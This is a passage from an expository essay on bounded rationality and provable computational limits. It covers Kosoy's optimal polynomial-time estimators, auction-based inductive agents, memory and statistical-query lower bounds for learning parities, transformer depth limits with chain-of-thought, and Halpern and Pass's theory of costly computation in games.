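Another framework requires the reasoner to be as fast as its rivals. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet on a number plate. A friend sees the number 7614829 go by and offers 10 to 1 that it isn't prime. Around that size, roughly one number in 16 is prime. The number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the chance by a factor of 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to about 24%. At those odds, anything above 9% makes the bet worth taking. (The friend wins, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.)

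The definition applies to a family of random questions. For each size k, a question x comes from a distribution D_k and has a correct answer f(x), which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A polynomial-time program P estimates the answer, and its error is the average of (P(x) − f(x))². P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

error of P ≤ error of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) eventually falls below every fixed power of 1/k and may depend on the rival.

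This imitates a fact about conditional expectation. Suppose someone rolls a die and tells us only that the result is above 3. We have to estimate a quantity that is 1 if the result is a six and 0 otherwise. The conditional probability, 1/3, is the estimate with the lowest average squared error, 2/9. An estimate of 1/2 would have an error of 1/4. In general, the conditional expectation has the lowest average squared error among all functions of the information we have. Kosoy replaces "all functions of the information we have" with "all functions we can compute in polynomial time".

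The resulting estimates behave much like probabilities. With some restrictions, adding the estimates for two mutually exclusive events gives an estimate for "one or the other", and dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an estimate for A given B. The estimates are also calibrated, so among questions with estimates near 0.3, about 30% have the answer "yes".

An optimal estimator is essentially unique. If P₁ and P₂ are both optimal, their average, (P₁ + P₂)/2, is also a polynomial-time estimator, and its error is lower than the mean of their two errors by a quarter of the mean of (P₁ − P₂)². For example, if P₁ always output 0.3 and P₂ always output 0.5, the error of their average would be 0.01 lower than the mean of their errors. Since no polynomial-time estimator can improve on an optimal one by more than a negligible amount, P₁ and P₂ must agree almost everywhere.

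Competing with every efficient method in a class comes close to bounded optimality for an agent scored on accuracy. Showing that a particular estimator is optimal usually requires a hardness proof. If one-way functions exist, some of them have a "hard-core bit", a yes-or-no property of a random input that no efficient program can guess from the output noticeably better than chance. The constant estimate 1/2 is then optimal, but this proof fails if one-way functions don't exist.

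Without hardness assumptions, Kosoy can still prove that optimal estimators exist, in a slightly weaker sense, if they may use advice, which is extra information that depends on the size of the question and the time available but not on the question itself. The advice only needs to contain the best short program for that size and time limit. Such a program exists because a finite list has a best entry, which is also why a bounded-optimal program exists. One can think of the advice as the result of a long calculation made in advance, though for some problems no program can make that calculation.

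The harder part is to show that rivals with polynomially more time gain little. Suppose we start with some time limit and keep squaring it. The lowest achievable error starts at 1/4 or less, because always guessing 1/2 guarantees that, and it can't fall below zero. So at most 25 squarings can lower it by 0.01 or more, and the rest barely help. The weaker sense of optimality allows for these exceptions, so its guarantee doesn't hold at every time scale, and we don't know in advance where the exceptions are.

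For some problems, the estimator can find the best program on its own. Suppose the question is whether the smaller prime factor of a large number ends in a 3. We cannot easily factor the number, but we can pick two primes and multiply them to get a random question whose answer we know. Kosoy calls a problem samplable if an efficient program can generate questions together with answers that are correct, or at least right on average. The estimator generates l⁴ examples, tries all programs of at most l bits on them, and uses the one with the lowest error. If l = 10, it tries about 2,000 programs on 10,000 examples. The whole procedure takes polynomial time as long as l grows only like the logarithm of the available time.

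We can therefore write down an estimator for the question about prime factors and prove that it is optimal without knowing whether factoring is hard. If a fast method of factoring exists, the estimator eventually finds and uses it. If none exists, it may do little better than always answering with the overall frequency of "yes". As with universal search, we know which program is optimal but not how well it does.

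The framework handles the bet on π badly. Suppose the only question of size k is whether the 2^k-th binary digit of π is 1. At each size, either the program that always outputs 0 or the one that always outputs 1 is exactly right. An optimal estimator must nearly match both programs at every large size, so it has to compute the digits. An estimate of 1/2 always has an error of 1/4, while one of the two programs has no error. Unless a polynomial-time program can compute these digits, no optimal estimator without advice exists.

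Kosoy proves this kind of impossibility for any problem whose answer depends only on the size. The proof needs no conjecture if the answers are uncomputable, for example if question k is whether program k ever stops. A designer can avoid the difficulty by drawing the digit's position at random from a range, but then has to find another argument that an optimal estimator exists, since nobody knows how to sample remote digits with their answers efficiently.

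### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues, who consider actions as well as beliefs, avoid this problem by judging an agent over one long sequence of choices. In each round, the agent sees some options, picks one, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The rivals are hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward for taking it.

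A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent may continue to reject it only if the agent also keeps testing it by taking the option it recommends. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

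In the π example, suppose the certain sum alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. One hypothesis recommends the certain sum and promises exactly that amount. Because this promise is always met, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.3 and 0.6 in alternate rounds. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting it too. The same is true of promises closer to 0.5, such as 0.499. The agent's estimates therefore average at least about 0.55 in the long run. Because the agent must not overestimate, it has to receive that much on average, which it can do only by taking the digit when the certain sum is 0.3 and the sum when it is 0.6.

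An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much soon run out of money. In each round n, the agent also pays hypothesis i a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²), so that every hypothesis gets endless further chances.

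With this allowance, the agent hands out about 16 units over the first 10,000 rounds, so its estimates can exceed its rewards by at most about 16 in total, or 0.0016 per round on average. But learning can be extremely slow. If other hypotheses are already bidding 0.5, hypothesis number 10 would need about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save enough from its allowance to outbid them. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would cut this to about 660 rounds, but the agent's estimates could then be too high by up to 0.033 per round on average over the first 10,000 rounds.

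The extra computation, by contrast, is almost as small as it could be. If every hypothesis takes at most on the order of g(t) steps in round t, some agent of this kind needs only on the order of g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can grow as slowly as we like. The agent can start with a few hypotheses and add new ones very gradually.

The factor q cannot be dropped. If the agent took only on the order of g(t) steps, one hypothesis in the class could run the agent, recommend an option the agent doesn't take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it, which violates the second condition. The argument works whenever the agent infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below 1. It is again a diagonal argument, so both the upper and the lower bound are unconditional.

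An efficient agent can match every hypothesis that takes on the order of t² steps, using only slightly more time, but it might do much worse than a hypothesis that takes t³ steps. Showing that the slower hypotheses offer no advantage requires a lower bound for the task or a hardness assumption. No polynomial-time agent can match all polynomial-time hypotheses at once.

The π example relies on a conjecture, as it did with logical induction. The digits must be unpredictable to the agent itself, which decides when to test each hypothesis and is slightly slower than the hypotheses it considers. A simpler guarantee holds without this assumption. If an efficient method can identify an option whose reward is certain to be at least some efficiently computable amount, the agent receives at least that amount on average.

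### Why not minimise regret?

The theory avoids regret because regret depends on what other options would have paid, which can be misleading when the environment predicts the agent. In one example, option 0 always pays 1/2. Option 1 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses option 0 in that round and nothing otherwise, so the agent gets nothing whenever it takes option 1.

A deterministic agent that always takes option 0 earns 5,000 in 10,000 rounds. By the usual measure its regret is also 5,000, because option 1 would supposedly have paid 10,000. An agent that alternates between the options has a regret of 2,500, the lowest any deterministic agent can achieve, but it earns only 2,500, so minimising regret halves the agent's income. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take option 0 almost always, because the hypothesis that recommends option 0 and predicts a reward of 1/2 is always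 right.

An agent can again achieve low regret if it tosses coins whose outcomes the environment can't predict. But Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality requires tossing coins.

Two such agents can also play a game against each other, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player can then guarantee itself at least 0.2 by defecting. By the paper's folk theorem, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves in this way, some pairs of agents that meet the two conditions come arbitrarily close to it. Any such agent whose hypotheses include the simplest ones earns at least its guaranteed amount in the long run.

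Some pairs therefore learn to cooperate nearly always, even though each agent considers only the current round. This can happen if both agents test the hypothesis "defect and get 1" in the same rounds. Each test then yields a reward of 0.2 rather than 1, so the hypothesis loses credibility. Agents that minimise regret always end up defecting in this game.

The theorem allows cooperation, but it also allows pairs that earn barely more than 0.2 each. An agent can satisfy both conditions and still earn a third of what it could have earned with a different learning history. This is a serious weakness for any claim that a reasoner does as well as possible. The conditions compare promises with results but don't account for how the other player would have responded to a different agent.

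Oesterheld and colleagues write that a theory of how best to use ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem "cannot exist". Their agents can be built for any sequence of decisions, whereas boundedly optimal programs are generally hard to design, but the agents are guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the limit.

### What Kosoy's agenda requires of a tractable reasoner

Kosoy has since developed a wider research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that could be used to show that an AI system is safe. It starts from AIXI and lists computational limits as its first problem. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), limiting the resources of the programs that AIXI considers typically makes the agent computable but still hopelessly slow.

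An agent can learn efficiently in some much simpler classes of environments. The standard example is a Markov decision process, which is always in one of several states and where the effect of an action depends only on the current state. If there are few states, an agent can learn to act well in polynomial time. But twenty objects with ten possible conditions each already give 10^20 states, so a realistic environment is far too big to treat this way.

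These efficient methods also assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. The agenda calls an irreversible bad outcome, such as the result of jumping off a cliff, a trap. With traps, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard for an agent that is unsure which of a few simple deterministic environments it is in. If P ≠ NP, no efficient program can plan exactly in this setting, so the limit again depends on an unproven conjecture once actions can have permanent effects. The agenda suggests looking for approximation algorithms, noting that researchers know the best achievable approximation for many NP-hard problems, assuming conjectures such as Unique Games.

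Traps also undermine the idea of competing in the long run, however much computing power the agent has. Suppose action A leads permanently to a good state and B to a bad one, or the reverse, and the agent doesn't know which. Its first choice may leave it in the bad state forever while some rival in the class chose correctly, so no regret bound can cover both possibilities. The agents that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer describe have to test hypotheses infinitely often, which would be a poor policy where a test could do permanent harm.

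Long learning times are sometimes unavoidable even without traps. Suppose an environment gives a reward only after the agent enters the correct 20-bit password, and lets it try again after each wrong attempt. The environment is simple to describe, but the agent needs about half a million attempts on average. This lower bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, because the agent has no way to find out the password except by guessing it. It also means that no learner can guarantee regret that grows only polynomially with the length of an environment's description.

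The agenda proposes to solve the computational problem with a "frugal universal prior", which would assign probabilities to environments in a way that favours simple descriptions. It would be rich enough for the real world, yet let an agent find a nearly optimal policy for each environment in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a prior. One candidate is a language for building large environments out of parts that don't interact and processes that run on different timescales. In one such language, the time needed to find the best policy is polynomial in the length of the description rather than in the number of states.

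*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also speculates that deep learning may already work with a prior of this kind. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy points out that neural networks provably cannot learn efficiently from arbitrary data, even when some network would fit the data perfectly. Since neural networks succeed on text, sound and images, the world presumably has some general property that makes it learnable, perhaps that it consists of parts. If so, the right comparison class would be narrower than "all polynomial-time programs", and competing with it might take much less computation. However, nobody can yet describe that class mathematically.

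Logical induction falls short of the agenda's requirements. It deals with beliefs and not with achieving goals, it has no useful rates of learning, and it learns from a fixed stream of theorems, which the agenda calls "astronomically inefficient". Under the agenda, an agent would ideally decide for itself which programs to run and learn from their outputs. To predict a slow program, it could then run that program on small inputs first instead of waiting for theorems about it to appear.

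Kosoy's agenda allows unproven conjectures. It aims to prove that a design is safe or, failing that, to reduce the question to precise, strongly supported conjectures, as cryptographers do. This seems a reasonable research strategy, since an explicit premise is easier to attack than an informal argument. But conjectures about learning agents are newer than the hypotheses refuted in the autumn of 2026, and far fewer people have tried to disprove them.

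## Restricting the machine until limits can be proved

The simulated mail sorter needed no conjecture because its machine could run only sequences of rules from a menu. Some machines that run a far wider range of programs are still weak enough for mathematicians to prove strong lower bounds about them. For general circuits, the best bounds are barely more than linear, and the larger bounds of November 2026 cover only algebraic circuits. If we limit a machine's states, access to data, memory or depth, we can prove that some tasks take it exponentially long or are impossible for it. These theorems need no hardness assumption, but anyone who applies them to a real system must show that it has the same limits.

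### Players who cannot count the rounds

Two players play exactly 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before (0.6 each for cooperating, 0.2 each for defecting, and 1 against 0 when only one defects). In the last round, defecting has no later cost, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then change round 100, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. For players without computational limits, constant defection is therefore the only equilibrium outcome, meaning the only one in which neither player could gain by changing its own strategy alone. Each player earns 20 points, while constant cooperation would have earned each of them 60.

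A finite automaton is a player with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. A two-state automaton can cooperate until the opponent defects and then defect forever, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger.

If each player's automaton is limited to 99 states, two grim triggers are in equilibrium. The only way to gain against a grim trigger is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which gains 0.4. Until then the opponent makes the same move every round, so an automaton that returned to an earlier state would repeat the same loop and never defect. It therefore needs 100 states, one for each round. An automaton with 99 states that ever defects must first do so by round 99. Defecting in round 99 gains 0.4 and then loses 0.4 in round 100, and defecting earlier loses more than it gains.

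Cooperation can survive even when the players have enough states to count the rounds. Russell and Subramanian describe a theorem that Abraham Neyman published in 1985 and that Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1994. A nearly cooperative equilibrium exists as long as each player's number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Roughly, the players begin with a long and complicated exchange of moves, and a player who deviates from it is punished. Following the exchange uses up the states they would need for counting. Russell and Subramanian call this essentially a bounded-optimality result with a limit on memory instead of speed, because each player chooses a program rather than individual moves.

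The limit on states is far stricter than it looks. In a 100-round game, seven bits of memory are enough to count the rounds, and 100 bits can record every move the opponent makes. A player with 2^100 states can therefore run any strategy, and the argument for constant defection applies again. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory has 64 billion bits, so the theorem supports cooperation between two such laptops only in games of well over 64 billion rounds. Even then, the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, because constant defection also remains an equilibrium for limited players.

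### Learners who see only averages

In one learning problem, some of the switches in a row of 50 are live, and flipping any live switch turns a lamp on or off. We see random settings of the switches and whether the lamp is on for each setting, and we have to work out which switches are live. The lamp is on exactly when an odd number of live switches are up, so computer scientists call this learning a parity. There are 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, possible sets of live switches.

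Michael Kearns introduced the statistical-query model in 1993 to study learning from noisy data. The learner asks for the average of some quantity over all examples, such as how often switch 7 is up while the lamp is on, and receives an answer correct to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Many standard learning methods can work with these averages alone, but Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 1994 that learning parities this way takes exponentially many queries.

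The proof starts from the fact that any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all switch settings. They are therefore uncorrelated, and uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions in space. The choice of live switches affects the exact answer to a query only through the query's component in the direction of the true parity. If the measured quantity lies between −1 and 1, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of the query's components along all the parities add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of τ = 0.01, at most 10,000 parities can have a component larger than τ, because 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. For every other parity, the average we would get if the lamp followed a coin toss is an acceptable reply.

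Such a reply rules out at most 10,000 candidates. There are 1.1 × 10^15 candidates, so the learner may need about 10^11 queries. In general it needs about 2^n × τ² queries, where n is the number of switches and τ is the tolerance. This number grows exponentially with n unless τ is exponentially small.

A learner that sees individual examples can solve the same problem almost instantly, because each example is an equation. Write x₁ = 1 if the first switch is live and 0 if not, and add modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. With three switches, we might see:

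- Switches 1 and 2 up, lamp on: x₁ + x₂ = 1
- Switches 2 and 3 up, lamp on: x₂ + x₃ = 1
- All three up, lamp off: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third leaves x₃ = 1. The second then gives x₂ = 0, and the first gives x₁ = 1. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations. With 50 switches, 50 independent equations are enough. Random examples sometimes follow from earlier ones, so we need a few more, but 60 examples determine the answer more than 99.9% of the time. Solving the equations takes on the order of 50³ = 125,000 steps.

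The exponential lower bound therefore holds for statistical-query learners but not for computers in general. It does not apply to Gaussian elimination, because that method combines exact equations instead of averages.

Noise makes elimination harder, but the bound still doesn't apply to every program. If one label in ten is wrong, 50 equations are all correct only about 0.5% of the time. A computer can try again with new examples, check each result against further examples, and expect to succeed within a thousand or so attempts. With 1,000 switches, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 10^-46, so retrying is hopeless. Cryptographers assume that no efficient program can learn large noisy parities, but the statistical-query bound doesn't prove this. Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found that an efficient program can learn a class of noisy parities in which only a few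 switches can be live, while no efficient statistical-query learner can.

Training a neural network by gradient descent comes close to obeying the restriction when each update averages over a large batch of examples and the computer rounds the result, because the network then receives little more than approximate averages. But with one example at a time and very precise arithmetic, a specially designed network can carry out elimination during its training. A designer who relies on the bound therefore has to check the batch size and the rounding.

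### Learners who cannot keep enough notes

Elimination has to store its equations. According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), the plain method takes (n + 1)² bits, or 2,601 bits for 50 switches. A more careful method rewrites the first k equations so that each gives one unknown in terms of the other n − k, which takes about k(n − k) bits. Storage peaks halfway through, at n²/4 bits, or 625 bits for 50 switches.

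A learner with hardly any memory can try the candidates one by one. It stores the current candidate in 50 bits, tests it on new examples and moves to the next candidate when an example contradicts it. Ruling out a wrong candidate takes two examples on average, so the search takes about 10^15 examples.

In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, Raz (2016) proved that a learner with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples to learn a parity, so there is no good compromise between these methods. In Raz's model, random examples arrive one at a time, and the learner can revisit only those it has stored. There is no limit on how long it can compute between examples. For 1,000 switches, the memory bound is 40,000 bits, while careful elimination uses about 250,000.

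The proof relies on a small memory having no room for most of what a learner might find out. A learner that has collected n/5 independent equations knows one of roughly 2^(4n²/25) possible sets of facts. A memory of cn² bits has only 2^(cn²) states, so if c is small, it can represent only a tiny share of these sets. Random examples will almost never lead to a set the memory can represent, so the learner has to throw information away. However, a memory doesn't have to store equations, and most of Raz's work goes into showing that any small memory can be replaced with a somewhat larger one whose states do correspond to sets of equations.

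Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager had conjectured a sharper result, that a learner needs at least n²/4 bits or at least 2^(n/4) examples. Raz points out that this is too strong. A learner with 2^(n/4) examples can discard all examples except those in which the last quarter of the switches are down. That leaves about 3n/4 unknowns, for which elimination takes only about 9n²/64 bits.

The theorem needs no conjecture because it measures what the memory retains, not how many steps the program takes. Raz contrasts this with computing from an input that the program can reread. In that setting, the known lower bounds on time for programs with little memory were all below n² steps.

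The theorem also proves unconditionally that a program can be near-optimal. Raz shows that if a machine with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory has to predict the lamp for each new setting of the switches, its advantage over guessing is exponentially small after fewer than exponentially many examples. A program that always guesses is therefore almost the best that such a machine can run, however fast the machine is. The similar result for pseudorandom functions had to assume that one-way functions exist.

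Raz turns this into a method of encryption. Alice and Bob share a secret set of live switches. To send a bit, Alice announces a random setting of the switches and sends the bit, flipped if that setting would turn the lamp on. If the key is a million bits long, an eavesdropper would need at least 40 billion bits of memory, or 5 gigabytes, to learn anything useful before the number of messages became exponential in the key's length. (Raz doesn't give the constant in the exponent, so a million bits may not be enough for the theorem to apply.) An eavesdropper with 32 gigabytes could break the code by elimination. The proof of security doesn't assume P ≠ NP, but Alice and Bob do need to know how much memory the eavesdropper has.

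Researchers have extended the theorem to other learning problems. *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (2017) confirms by a new method that if only ℓ of the n switches are live, the learner needs either memory on the order of nℓ bits or a number of examples exponential in ℓ. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) extends the theorem to noisy labels. One of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), proves bounds of this kind for regression, where the unknowns are real numbers.

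The bound can fail if the learner is allowed to reread the data. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) proves that a learner that makes a fixed number of passes over the same examples still needs quadratic memory or exponentially many examples. But with n^O(log n) passes, memory on the order of n bits is enough. Raz's theorem therefore does not cover a machine with a small working memory that can reread a data file at will.

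### Networks with a fixed number of layers

A transformer has a limit that follows from its design. In each layer, every token collects information from other tokens once, and the number of layers stays the same however long the text is. We can turn such a network into a circuit of fixed depth whose gates may have any number of inputs. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) distinguishes two cases:

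- If the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, AND, OR and NOT gates are enough. Complexity theorists call this class of circuits AC⁰.
- If the precision grows with the length of the text, the circuit also needs majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. This class is TC⁰.

A network stays in the same complexity class if we widen it or add blank tokens to the text, as long as the growth is polynomial.

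In the early 1980s, mathematicians proved that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute the parity of n bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of this result for random inputs. A circuit with s gates and depth d computes parity correctly with probability at most 1/2 + 2^(−κn/(log s)^(d−1)), where κ is some positive constant. This proves, without any conjecture, that a fixed-depth transformer with fixed precision does almost no better than guessing on long enough inputs. But the inputs may have to be very long. For a circuit with a billion gates and a depth of 10, (log s)^(d−1) is about 2 × 10^13, so even if κ were 1, the bound would mean little for inputs of fewer than 20 trillion bits.

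With precision that grows like log n, a network can count the ones and work out the parity, so theorists turn to tasks in which order matters. One such task is to find the final orientation of a dodecahedron after a list of n rotations, each chosen from the 60 that leave it looking the same. A person can do this by turning the solid step by step, and a circuit can do it in about log n layers by combining neighbouring rotations in pairs. Researchers have shown that a fixed-depth transformer with this precision does hardly better than guessing one of the 60 orientations, but their result depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. NC¹ is the class of circuits with two-input gates and a depth on the order of log n. As of September 2026, nobody had proved the conjecture.

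In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first unconditional bound for ordinary transformers with several layers. The bound applies to the decoder-only design of most language models, in which a token can attend only to earlier tokens. In their task, the text contains L lookup tables followed by a question. The model has to look something up in one table, use the result and an extra number from the question to look something up in the next, and so on. The tables appear in reverse order, so the one needed last comes first, and it is also the longest.

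The tokens of the longest table can't attend to the question or the other tables, so their computation can't depend on which entry will matter. Later tokens have to retrieve the right entry, but they must first go through the other tables to determine which one it is. The proof treats each layer as a round of messages of limited size. Chen and colleagues find, layer by layer, a large collection of different tables that produce identical messages. After L layers, the last token's state is the same for tables that require different answers.

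Let H be the number of attention heads in a layer, d the number of entries in each head's vectors and p the number of bits per entry. A model with L layers fails on some texts of n tokens if H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)). A very small model with L + 1 layers succeeds. Chen and colleagues avoid the usual obstacles to circuit lower bounds because their proof relies on the rule that tokens cannot attend to later tokens. They show that a comparable bound for transformers without this restriction would also be a breakthrough for threshold circuits.

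The theorem requires an extremely large n. In a model with 12 layers, 12 heads, 64 entries per vector and 16-bit numbers, H × d × p is 12,288, and the theorem applies only to texts whose length in tokens has more than 10^15 digits. Even with two layers, the text would need about 10^1047 tokens. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) therefore uses the bound only as conceptual motivation.

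The table shows which of the best-known limits researchers have proved.

| Limit on long inputs | Kind of transformer | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot compute parity | Fixed depth and fixed precision | Proved |
| Cannot go through L tables with extra inputs | L layers, decoder-only, small for the length of the text | Proved |
| Needs on the order of n written steps for parity, multiplication or the median | Each attention head reads exactly one token | Proved |
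| Cannot track a series of rotations | Fixed depth, precision on the order of log n | Assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Cannot tell whether a network has a path between two points | Fixed depth, precision on the order of log n | Assumes a similar conjecture |

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that the unconditional bound covers only the more complicated task with extra inputs. It adds that the question appears to be open for the simpler task of following a plain chain of lookups, such as finding the employer of somebody's neighbour's sister.

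### What written steps change

A model that writes down intermediate results can read them in its next pass, so each written token adds another round of computation. With L written steps, a single-layer transformer can go through the L tables by looking up one entry in each pass. Chen and colleagues' theorem therefore also proves, without a conjecture, that written steps can help. Earlier arguments went much further, showing that written steps let a transformer carry out any polynomial-time program, but they relied on the assumption that some such programs are beyond TC⁰.

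*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if it writes on the order of log n tokens. For a text of a million tokens, log n is about 20. With hard attention, in which each head reads exactly one token, parity, multiplication and finding the median require on the order of n steps, according to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026). *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that these step counts are nearly exact and that models can learn to reach them.

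He and colleagues tested the effect by training small transformers on the rotations. Without written steps, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow roughly the first 8, 30 and 110 rotations, respectively. Networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even for 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from random guessing, so the improvement evidently came from the content of the steps rather than the extra tokens.

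Networks that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, also did no better than guessing. Limited depth can hardly explain this, since four layers could combine about 30 rotations in one pass when training provided every intermediate answer. Training probably failed to find a solution that the network could have represented.

### Checking that a real system obeys the restriction

Trained networks often don't satisfy the assumptions of the models that theorists use for them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do with experiments on 19 tasks. Theories that assume hard attention predict that a transformer can't tell whether most of its input bits are ones. Small transformers learned to do this and still succeeded on inputs eight times longer than any in training. The theorems behind the prediction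 are correct, but real attention takes weighted averages over many tokens, which makes counting easy.

A failure doesn't confirm the restriction either. The networks could not learn parity, as several theories predict, but they failed to fit even their training examples. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that the obstacle was training, not the network's capacity. They also prove that a retrieval task with m-bit keys needs a width that grows roughly like 2^m if attention can only take plain averages, while a single ordinary attention head needs a width on the order of m. As with elimination, the exponential lower bound holds for one method but not for another.

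To apply these theorems soundly, one has to establish the restriction independently, from how the system is built and what it has access to. This is easiest for physical resources. If a device has 5 kilobytes of memory and sees each example once, every program it runs is subject to Raz's limit, including programs nobody has thought of. The statistical-query model restricts the method instead, so one has to show that the device can't run another method. The size of the problem matters too, because a real restriction can still have no effect at the lengths in use, as with the 12-layer transformer.

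Some AI systems have a fixed depth by design. He and colleagues mention Jev, which answers after a single pass, and reward models that grade another model's reasoning in one pass. They argue that such a grader can check a chain of reasoning only if each step follows from a few earlier ones by a shallow computation. If a step hides a long series of rotations, the grader would have to redo them, which it can't do if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

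Most current language models are not restricted in this way. Fortnow notes that they have about a hundred layers, but they can reason in writing and run their own code. A very shallow circuit can compute each step of an ordinary computer's work from the previous step, so a model that writes down each step in turn can carry out any polynomial-time program. It can also write a program for Gaussian elimination and run it. Limits on such a system are limits on polynomial-time programs in general, and proving such limits usually requires an unproven conjecture.

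The designer whose machine has one second to look for a clique faces the same difficulty, since the machine is an ordinary computer with plenty of memory. The designer could replace it with a fixed-depth network and might then prove that no other network of that kind scores higher. But someone who kept the computer might find a program that scores higher than the network.

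## Charging for computation

Another way to define an optimum is to leave the machine unrestricted and have the utility function subtract a penalty for running time from the value of the result. In Russell and Subramanian's utility function, for example, each second of computation lowered the score by a fixed amount. However hard the task really is, the penalty for further computation eventually exceeds any improvement it could bring. Halpern and Pass (2014) developed this idea into a general theory of games in *Algorithmic Rationality*.

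### Paying for each run

In an ordinary game, players choose actions. In a game with costly computation, each player chooses a machine, meaning a program that reads the player's private information t and outputs an action. A complexity function C assigns a number to every run of every machine. The number can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program, or the trouble of giving up a familiar program for a new one. For a single player, the value of a machine M is

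Σ Pr(t) × u(t, M(t), C(M, t)),

where the utility u depends on the input, the action and the price of that run.

In their main example, a player sees a random odd number between 2^100 and 2^101 and has to decide whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. Printing a fixed answer is free, while any longer computation costs $2. About 2.9% of odd numbers of this size are prime.

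| Program | Average payoff | Price | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the number, then answer correctly | $2 | $2 | $0 |
| Always answer "composite" | −$27 | $0 | −$27 |
| Always answer "prime" | −$971 | $0 | −$971 |
| Always pass | $1 | $0 | $1 |

Passing is best, even though polynomial-time tests for primality exist. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so above roughly 2,900 bits a player who always answers "composite" earns more than one who passes. For any single number, the best program prints the right answer without computing anything, so the optimum is informative only for a distribution of inputs, as with the scrambled string.

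The example is easy to solve because the only free programs are the three that print a fixed output, and every other program costs as much as the prize. Suppose instead that the player can test whether the number is divisible by 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, at one cent per division. The test for a prime p finds a factor in 1/p of the numbers left by the earlier tests. Finding a factor lets the player earn $2 by answering instead of $1 by passing, so a test is worth one cent as long as p is below 100. A player who tries the 24 odd primes below 100 and then passes finds a factor 76% of the time, spends just under nine cents on average and nets about $1.67.

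That program is the best in a fixed list of trial divisions. If the player can run any program and pays for each step, the optimum depends on the cheapest way to recognise primes, which nobody knows. An optimum still exists. At one cent a step, a program can beat passing only if it averages fewer than 100 steps, because the prize is $2. Only finitely many combinations of answers and running times meet this limit, so one of them must be best.

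### How prices change a game

Charging for computation can leave a two-player game without an equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass charge 1 point for playing a fixed move and 2 points for randomising. Before charges, some fixed move earns at least as much on average against any opponent as any random mixture does, and its charge is 1 point lower, so neither player would randomise in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them could gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

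The problem remains if the first 10,000 steps are free and only later ones are charged. A program that tosses T coins can only play a move with probability m/2^T for some integer m, which is never exactly 1/3, but it can come extremely close. A player can toss two coins, assign a move to each of three outcomes, try again on the fourth, and play rock if the free steps run out. If both players do this, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing programs.

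Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if players are not charged for randomising, have finitely many possible inputs, and choose from a finite list of programs. The result also assumes that a program can compute the payoffs and probabilities. Under these conditions, each program acts as a move in an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem applies. The proof needs no hardness assumption.

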